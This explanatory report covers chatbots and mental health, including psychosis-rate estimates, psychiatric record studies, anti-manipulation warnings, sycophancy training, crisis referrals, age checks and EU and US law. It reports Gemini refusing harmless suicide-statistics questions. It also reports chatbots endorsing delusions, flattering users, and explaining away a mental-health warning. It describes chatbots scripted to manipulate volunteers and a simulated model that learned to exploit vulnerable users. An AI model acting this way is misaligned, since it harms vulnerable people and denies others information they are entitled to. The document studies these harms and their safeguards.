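OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

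OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. It notes that even a very accurate test for a rare condition may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its methods keep changing.

None of these figures counts people whom ChatGPT harmed. Someone may write about suicide because she was already planning it, and the reply may help her. The 0.07% figure isn't obviously high, either. Surveys suggest that around 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder at any given time. The ChatGPT figure may be lower because people with these disorders use it less than others do, or because most of them show no symptoms in a typical week's messages. The estimate doesn't show that psychosis is more common among users than among other people.

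### What psychiatrists have recorded

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of 53,974 people who had contact with psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. The notes of 126 patients mentioned ChatGPT or chatbots. For 38 of them, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Delusions accounted for 11 of the 38. The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in ways that might help their mental health, such as for company or to learn about their condition.

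The study can't show how common the harm is, because nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots. Healthcare in Europe reports that Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the work, believes it found only "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks such notes increased over time partly because staff became more aware.

A newer American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. It found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that worsened their psychosis.

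Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for harmless purposes such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Another possible reason is that clinicians take a fuller history from new patients and so hear more about chatbots.

| Source | What the rate measures | Rate |
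|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Olsen and colleagues | Psychiatric patients with notes suggesting harm, over 33 months | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients with notes of chatbot-worsened psychosis, over 40 months | 0.013% |

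The first three rates are shares of different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, which include a rate of 0.01% of messages. But a share of patients over three years need not match a share of messages, so the agreement is not evidence that either is right.

### How many users would become ill anyway?

Some people who use chatbots would develop psychosis even if chatbots were harmless. A 2019 meta-analysis by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues found that about 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 215,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would develop one within a year, or more than 4,000 a week. The true number could be higher, because many users are young adults, and psychosis often begins at that age.

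Many of those people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they became ill, and some would have discussed their new beliefs with it. We would therefore expect the press to report a few hundred striking cases whether or not chatbots cause psychosis.

A real effect could easily go unnoticed. By the same arithmetic, if using ChatGPT raised the risk by 5%, there would be nearly 11,000 extra cases a year, and nobody could tell which ones they were. The increase might not be visible in national statistics either. Denmark, with about 6 million people, would expect around 1,600 new cases a year, and that number typically varies by about 40 through chance. If a third of Danes used chatbots and their risk rose by 5%, there would be only about 27 more cases.

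### Cause, amplifier, subject or symptom

A chatbot could be involved in a psychotic illness in at least four ways. It could start the illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen an existing one. It could merely supply the subject of the delusions, as radio and implanted microchips did for earlier patients. Or the illness could lead to heavy chatbot use, since a person in a manic episode may be awake all night and eager to talk.

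Bergson and colleagues sorted their 28 patients into similar categories. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18, become the focus of the delusions in 6, and set off new symptoms in only 3, who had previously been healthy. One patient fitted none of the categories. Most of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, but 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been hospitalised for psychiatric reasons, so few had been entirely well before.

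The classification is informative, but it can't settle how much of the harm chatbots cause. The rating system has not been clinically validated, and a clinician who reads that a delusion grew during weeks of chatting has to guess whether it would have grown anyway. The system also has no category for cases where illness led to heavy chatbot use, so some of the 18 cases rated "amplified" could be of that kind.

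Another 28 patients had delusions involving AI, but their notes did not mention chatbot use. This suggests that AI can become the subject of a delusion without any chatbot conversations.

More than one explanation can apply to the same patient. Someone in the early stages of mania might start chatting all night because she is ill, then become much worse because the chatbot agrees with her. Distinguishing between the explanations still matters for treatment, because taking the chatbot away would probably help if its replies were making her worse, but might leave her just as ill if it only supplied the subject of her delusions.

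Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He now argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the evidence can suggest how chatbots might cause or worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do. The psychiatrist John Torous also says there is no definitive evidence that chatbots could cause new psychosis.

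Østergaard and Torous disagree less than it seems, because they are discussing different people. Østergaard's advice is a precaution for people who are already ill, which can be sensible even without proof of cause. Torous is talking about people who were not psychotic before, for whom the evidence is much weaker. Worsening is the best supported of the four explanations, because chat logs show chatbots endorsing delusions and experiments show that agreement can make healthy people more confident.

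*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026) describes a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* in which researchers from Northeastern University London and King's College London link emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and self-harm. The researchers also mention possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness. Their paper draws on existing research, so it can't be stronger evidence of cause than the studies behind it, despite the article's headline that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm.

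### Time order, dose and recovery

If chatbots cause psychosis, chatbot use should begin before symptoms do. This order is hard to establish because subtle changes in thinking and behaviour often begin a year or more before a first psychotic episode. Clinical notes record when the patient came for help, which may be much later than those first changes.

In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a medical professional with no previous psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through GPT-4o. Her delusion followed the conversations, which seems to implicate the chatbot, but she began them after a 36-hour "sleep deficit", and sleep loss can itself cause psychotic symptoms. Another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather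 than the primary cause.

If heavier users suffered more harm, that would also suggest that chatbots contribute to it. The best-known cases, such as that of Eugene Torres, involved very heavy use. But all the explanations except mere subject matter predict that heavy users will tend to be more ill, because illness can increase use as well as result from it. Stronger evidence would be symptoms that worsened after a patient began using chatbots more for a reason unrelated to her condition, such as a new job that required her to work with one all day.

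Recovery after someone stops using a chatbot is similarly ambiguous evidence of what caused the harm. Patients often stop when they enter hospital, where they also sleep, take medication and spend time with other people. Sometimes people lose the belief before they stop using the chatbot. Allan Brooks, for example, lost faith in ChatGPT after a second chatbot contradicted it.

The woman who sought her brother recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, then relapsed three months later. By then she had returned to the chatbot, but she had also stopped the medication and resumed taking prescription stimulants.

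### Studies that could decide

According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard wants clinicians to begin by publishing case reports with their patients' consent. Such reports have no comparison group. Clinics could provide one by asking every new patient about chatbot use and asking similar people without psychosis the same questions. Even then, heavier use among the patients could be an early symptom of psychosis rather than a cause.

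Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that include chat logs. Researchers could follow several thousand people at high risk of psychosis, such as those with mild symptoms or a parent with psychosis, and record their sleep, symptoms and chatbot use every week. If chatbot use regularly increased before symptoms did, and not the other way round, the explanation that illness leads to heavy use would be less convincing. The study would also need to record events such as break-ups, which could cause both heavier use and worse symptoms.

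Changes to chatbots could provide stronger evidence, because users don't choose when they happen. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI briefly made GPT-4o more sycophantic with an update. Researchers with access to health records could check whether psychiatric emergencies rose soon afterwards among ChatGPT users but not among other people. The update may have been too short-lived to produce a visible effect, but a feature such as memory that reached some countries months before others would allow a longer comparison.

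The most convincing study would again be a company's randomised trial of a less sycophantic chatbot. The trial would need about 2.2 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10% fall in OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07%. A university could not recruit that many, but they would be less than 1% of ChatGPT's users. The company would also need to measure participants' health outside the chat, with their consent, because people who dislike being contradicted might take their delusions to another chatbot.

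## What protects vulnerable users, and how well does it work?

In two 2026 experiments, warnings that appeared during a conversation made people less likely to follow a manipulative chatbot. Labels that only disclose AI authorship seem to do little. Some newer models are much less likely than GPT-4o to encourage a delusion, although others are not. Several governments now require safeguards such as break reminders and age checks, but there is far less evidence that these work. As in the research on persuasion itself, most of the good evidence comes from volunteers who weren't chosen for being vulnerable.

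### Labels that disclose AI authorship

Labels telling readers that AI wrote a text are meant to make them more sceptical of it. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that the EU's AI Act requires such labels and two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have required them too.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

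Most participants believed the label they saw, including 95% of those told the author was an AI. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and the AI label made almost no difference. At most, the label could plausibly have reduced the effect by 1.7 points compared with no label. Older participants moved about 3 points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human, but this comparison doesn't show that an AI label protects them better than no label.

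The label in this experiment described the AI as an expert, which may have reassured some readers and put off others. Earlier results on labeling were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 literature survey, describes one experiment in which people found the same arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. In another, a label lowered people's opinion of the source but not their willingness to use its advice. The Debrief describes research in which disclosing AI involvement made true claims seem less credible and false ones more credible.

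An AI label is of little use to someone who has chosen to open a chatbot. Ruth knows she is talking to a machine, but she doesn't know that the investment firm earns a commission. Disclosing the commission might not be enough either. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect of the steering.

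### Warnings during the conversation

General warnings helped in some experiments and in the simulated spirals, but made no detectable difference in the conspiracy trials or with biased writing assistants. Two tools from 2026 instead flag individual suspicious messages as they appear.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about, such as managing money. The chatbot secretly steered all of them towards a harmful belief. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, these participants saw a tag under each manipulative reply naming the kind of pressure it used. They could click on the reply to see the relevant words highlighted and an explanation of the hidden incentive.

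People without the tool moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, while people with it moved 3.3. Those with the tool also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less. Their willingness to act on its advice fell too, but by less than their trust.

However, the tool only displayed the tactic the chatbot had chosen before writing each reply, so it did not have to detect anything. Smith and colleagues also had a language model try to identify the tactics from the text alone, but it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance. Two human judges agreed with each other only moderately. A firm that manipulates its customers is unlikely to disclose its tactics, so a tool in real use would have to detect them. The 12-point difference shows what such a tool might achieve if its detection were nearly perfect.

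The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the tool would make people reject good advice. Some participants may have reported a smaller change because they had just learned that the chatbot was supposed to be manipulating them.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a working detector in which a second AI model reads the conversation and an animated dog beside the chat barks when that model finds something suspicious. They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot scripted to send ten manipulative messages. Some flattered the user, and one praised a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative. Each form of protection in the table had 30 participants.

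| Protection | Share of manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Live warning that the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written response | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning did reliably better than no protection. Of the people who received it, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of the control group. The groups were too small to show that the warning worked better than a briefing, or that asking for a written response made it less effective.

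The warnings changed what participants did but didn't make them better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones, and no form of protection reliably increased flagging. They flagged flattery only 4% of the time and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it. The experiment didn't test the same suggestions without flattery, so participants may have followed some of them just because they were appealing.

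About three in ten of the dog's barks were at messages scripted to be harmless. In ordinary use, manipulative messages would probably be much rarer than 10 in 28, so a larger share of the barks would be false alarms. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people gradually stop paying attention to repeated computer security warnings, and the same could happen with the barks.

Someone in a delusional spiral might respond very differently from these volunteers. When Eugene Torres saw a message advising him to get mental help, ChatGPT explained it away, and a chatbot could also explain away a barking dog's warning. Smith and colleagues also worry that a tool like theirs could make people feel safe continuing to talk to a manipulative chatbot when they would be better off leaving.

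Privacy is another problem, because a tool that checks every message has to read some of the most personal things people write. The dog's designers chose a detector whose successors could run on the user's own computer, but the detector in the experiment ran on a server.

### Training models to agree less

Changing the chatbot also protects people who would never install a tool or heed a warning. OpenAI scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy during training and used the scores to train the model. In the company's own tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5.

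Delusions need separate tests, because a model could stop flattering users about their work and still agree that their neighbours are spies. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) reports a test of five models on the same increasingly delusional conversation, at three lengths. GPT-4o, the oldest model, did badly, as did the newer Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were much safer. As the conversation grew longer, the first three tended to get worse, but the other two intervened more firmly, so safeguards don't have to weaken in long conversations.

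Another test measured how readily models try to persuade people of extreme views, and had a similar result. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases when the topic was plainly harmful. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so, but that Gemini had become worse. Both tests suggest that safety depends on what a developer trains for and doesn't automatically improve with each new model. The developers have all released newer models since then, so these results may not apply to the models people use today.

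Users can also lose something they value when a chatbot becomes less agreeable. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. GPT-4o may have been harming some of the protesters, since people often like flattery even when it harms them. But lonely users may also have lost a real source of comfort.

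In 2024 Bethanie Maples and colleagues reported that 30 of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Neither these accounts nor most accounts of harm can show what would have happened without the app. A developer that wants to make a companion less flattering could reduce the risk to users who rely on it by changing it gradually and telling them in advance.

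### Crisis referrals and break reminders

Crisis referral means recognising signs that a user may be suicidal and directing them to a helpline or other human help. In a 2025 paper, Ryan McBain and colleagues tested how well chatbots judge the danger by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions directly and never answered the most dangerous ones. All three chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. Gemini often refused even harmless questions, such as requests for statistics. Such refusals can do harm, because a worried parent or a frightened teenager may have nobody else to ask.

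A referral also doesn't guarantee that the person gets help. OpenAI says that before Adam Raine died, ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Companies could learn more about whether referrals lead to help by asking users, with their consent, whether they contacted anyone afterward.

Under a California law signed in September, operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that in a given week, 150 of every 100,000 teenage users show real signs of suicidal planning, and that the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly alert 135 families and needlessly alarm about 1,000. Many parents would accept that trade. But an alert could endanger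 a teenager with a violent parent, and other teenagers might stop confiding in anyone.

Break reminders are easy to add but probably weak. OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, and California requires companion chatbot operators to show one every three hours to users they know are minors. At that rate, Torres, who chatted for up to 16 hours a day, would have seen about five on his longest days. He had already dismissed a much stronger message. Most people in the month-long ChatGPT trial chatted for little more than five minutes a day, so they would hardly ever have seen a reminder.

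Some laws also require regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. In 2026 Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that these reminders could hurt isolated people by reminding them that the companion they depend on can't care about them. Their argument is plausible but needs testing. A company could easily test it by randomly varying the reminders' wording and frequency, then asking users how they feel some weeks later.

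### Age checks

Companies can ask users for a date of birth, estimate their age from how they use the product, or check a selfie or identity document. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT users. If it can't tell whether someone is an adult, it gives them the version meant for teenagers until they prove their age.

Character.AI went further after several families sued it. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters and offered them other features, such as interactive stories. This removes the risk of long private conversations on that app, provided the company can tell who is under 18. But it may send some teenagers to apps with fewer safeguards, and it takes the characters away from teenagers they were helping. The company could measure these effects by comparing the wellbeing of users just under and just over 18, who should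 otherwise be very similar.

Age checks reduce everyone's privacy, including adults'. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which it had collected for age checks. New York's latest chatbot law is meant to limit this risk. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, companies must use several methods of checking age, including one that doesn't rely on government identification, and must delete the data afterwards.

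Age is also a poor guide to vulnerability. Ruth, Torres and Allan Brooks would all pass an age check. To give vulnerable adults special protection, a company would have to infer from their messages who was grieving, lonely or ill. This is more intrusive than checking a birth date, and a manipulative chatbot could use the same information to choose its targets. Many adults would also resent being judged too fragile for an ordinary conversation. Safeguards that apply to everyone avoid these problems. For example, a company can stop its chatbot from pressuring users to stay when they try to leave, without identifying which of them are lonely.

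### Testing for manipulation before release

Google DeepMind tests its most capable models for manipulation before it releases them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result.

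Google also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to prompt a closer look before a model reaches the critical level. If a model reaches that level, staff must add safeguards, test them and make a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether Google can release the model.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two tests much like the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. One counted manipulative tactics in Gemini's replies to a simulated user. In the other, 421 people in the UK talked to a model instructed to persuade them, while 189 others read flashcards for comparison.

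Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. It was not detectably better at changing people's minds, and Google reported that the results were not close to the alert threshold. Google therefore released the model but promised to keep monitoring its increased use of these tactics.

These tests could easily miss harm to vulnerable users. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to exploit 2% of users and treated the rest normally. A group of that size would include only about eight of the 421 people who talked to Google's chatbot, too few to affect the average much. Each participant also had only one conversation, whereas a delusional spiral can take weeks.

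The framework also mainly covers people who misuse a model to cause large-scale harm. The 2026 version adds a lower level, for harm that is significant but not severe, to some other dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, but not to manipulation. A chatbot that cost a few thousand widows their savings might never reach the critical level, although Google's other safety policies could still apply.

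Outsiders can't easily judge how cautious the process is, because the report on Gemini 3 Pro doesn't specify how large an effect would trigger an alert. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review of the next version, criticizes Google for giving only a quick summary of its safety tests. However, King writes that Google has published all the materials needed to run its experiments on people, so independent researchers could repeat them with other models or with groups that Google didn't test.

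Developers don't agree on how seriously to treat manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework for assessing such capabilities and said it would handle the risk through measures such as its rules on how people may use its models.

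### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned two forms of manipulation since February 2025. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

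Suppose Ruth lives in the EU and buys the annuity after the chatbot tells her not to undo Tom's lifetime of looking after her. To apply the first ban, a regulator would have to establish everything in the table.

| Requirement | Possible evidence in Ruth's case |
|---|---|
| A manipulative or deceptive technique | The line about Tom, and silence about the commission |
| Her ability to make an informed decision was appreciably impaired | The message made her feel guilty and left out the exit charge |
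| She made a decision she would not otherwise have made | She had written that she was leaning towards a savings account |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | She can't get her money back without a heavy charge |

The Act may still apply even if nobody wrote the line on purpose and the firm's software found it by trial and error. It covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.

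The second ban may not cover Ruth, although she seems like the kind of person it was written to protect. She is 70, so the ban could apply if the chatbot exploited something connected with her age. Her grief is less likely to count as a vulnerability under the ban. The Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness, for example, because anyone can experience it, although exploiting a lonely person could still break the first ban.

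Significant harm is probably the hardest part to prove. Suppose the firm's records show that the line about Tom raised the share of widowed customers who bought an annuity from 10% to 14%. That would be strong evidence that the line changes decisions. But 10 of every 14 buyers would have bought one anyway, and we couldn't tell from the figures whether Ruth was one of them. She might also turn out to be better off with the annuity. Causation is even harder to prove with a delusion, because the illness may have led to the heavy chatbot use.

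The words "reasonably likely" help the regulator, because it doesn't have to show that the chatbot harmed any particular person. It could argue that pressing bereaved people to buy something they can't easily cancel is bound to cause some of them serious losses. The firm would presumably answer that most customers were satisfied. Still, without the requirement of significant harm, the ban might cover ordinary advertising, or a chatbot that repeatedly urges people to take their medicine.

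The Act also places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code also requires a "state-of-the-art" safety framework (quoted in METR, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

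The Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the code since August 2026. But the code describes manipulation mainly as a threat to large populations and important decision-makers, so a developer could follow it closely without testing how its model treats one person in distress.

### What American authorities have done

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots and children. The table gives the position in December 2026.

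| Measure | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Crisis referral, and reminders every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Crisis referral, disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, and break reminders for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 1119 | Time limits for minors, safety plans and alerts to parents | Signed in September 2026 |
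| New York's S9051B | Ban on twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Letter from 42 attorneys general | Requests for tests, audits and warnings | Sent in December 2025; not binding |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Orders to seven companies to supply information | Opened in September 2025 |

The earlier laws mostly require companies to disclose information to users or refer them to help. SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often their chatbots referred users to a crisis service, but the reports won't show what happened to those users afterwards.

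A new New York law bars chatbots, when talking to under-18s, from suggesting that they have emotions or a real relationship with the child, using flattery, or encouraging secrecy (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Flattery and claims of emotion were both common in the chat logs of harmed users, so the law at least targets the right behaviour.

New York's restrictions also apply to chatbots in general, not only companion apps, with exceptions for those limited to purposes such as customer service, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). They protect anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, so adults who refuse an age check will get the same version as children. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

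Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by Levy, objects that the law leaves several categories vague or undefined. For instance, it is unclear whether telling a 12-year-old that her poem is good counts as flattery. A cautious company might make its chatbot cold or have it avoid emotional subjects. This could most affect children with the least support elsewhere, because adolescents who preferred a warm chatbot in the study by Kim and colleagues tended to have more stress and poorer family relationships.

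The attorneys general sent their letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI. They warned that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might already break state laws, and asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, and notices to users exposed to harmful replies. The letter has no legal force, but states can make the same arguments in court. In October 2026, according to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

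The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is also about children and teenagers. The agency ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm. This kind of inquiry gathers information and does not itself lead to penalties. It could still be valuable if it reveals the internal records outsiders need to judge how far companies optimise for engagement.
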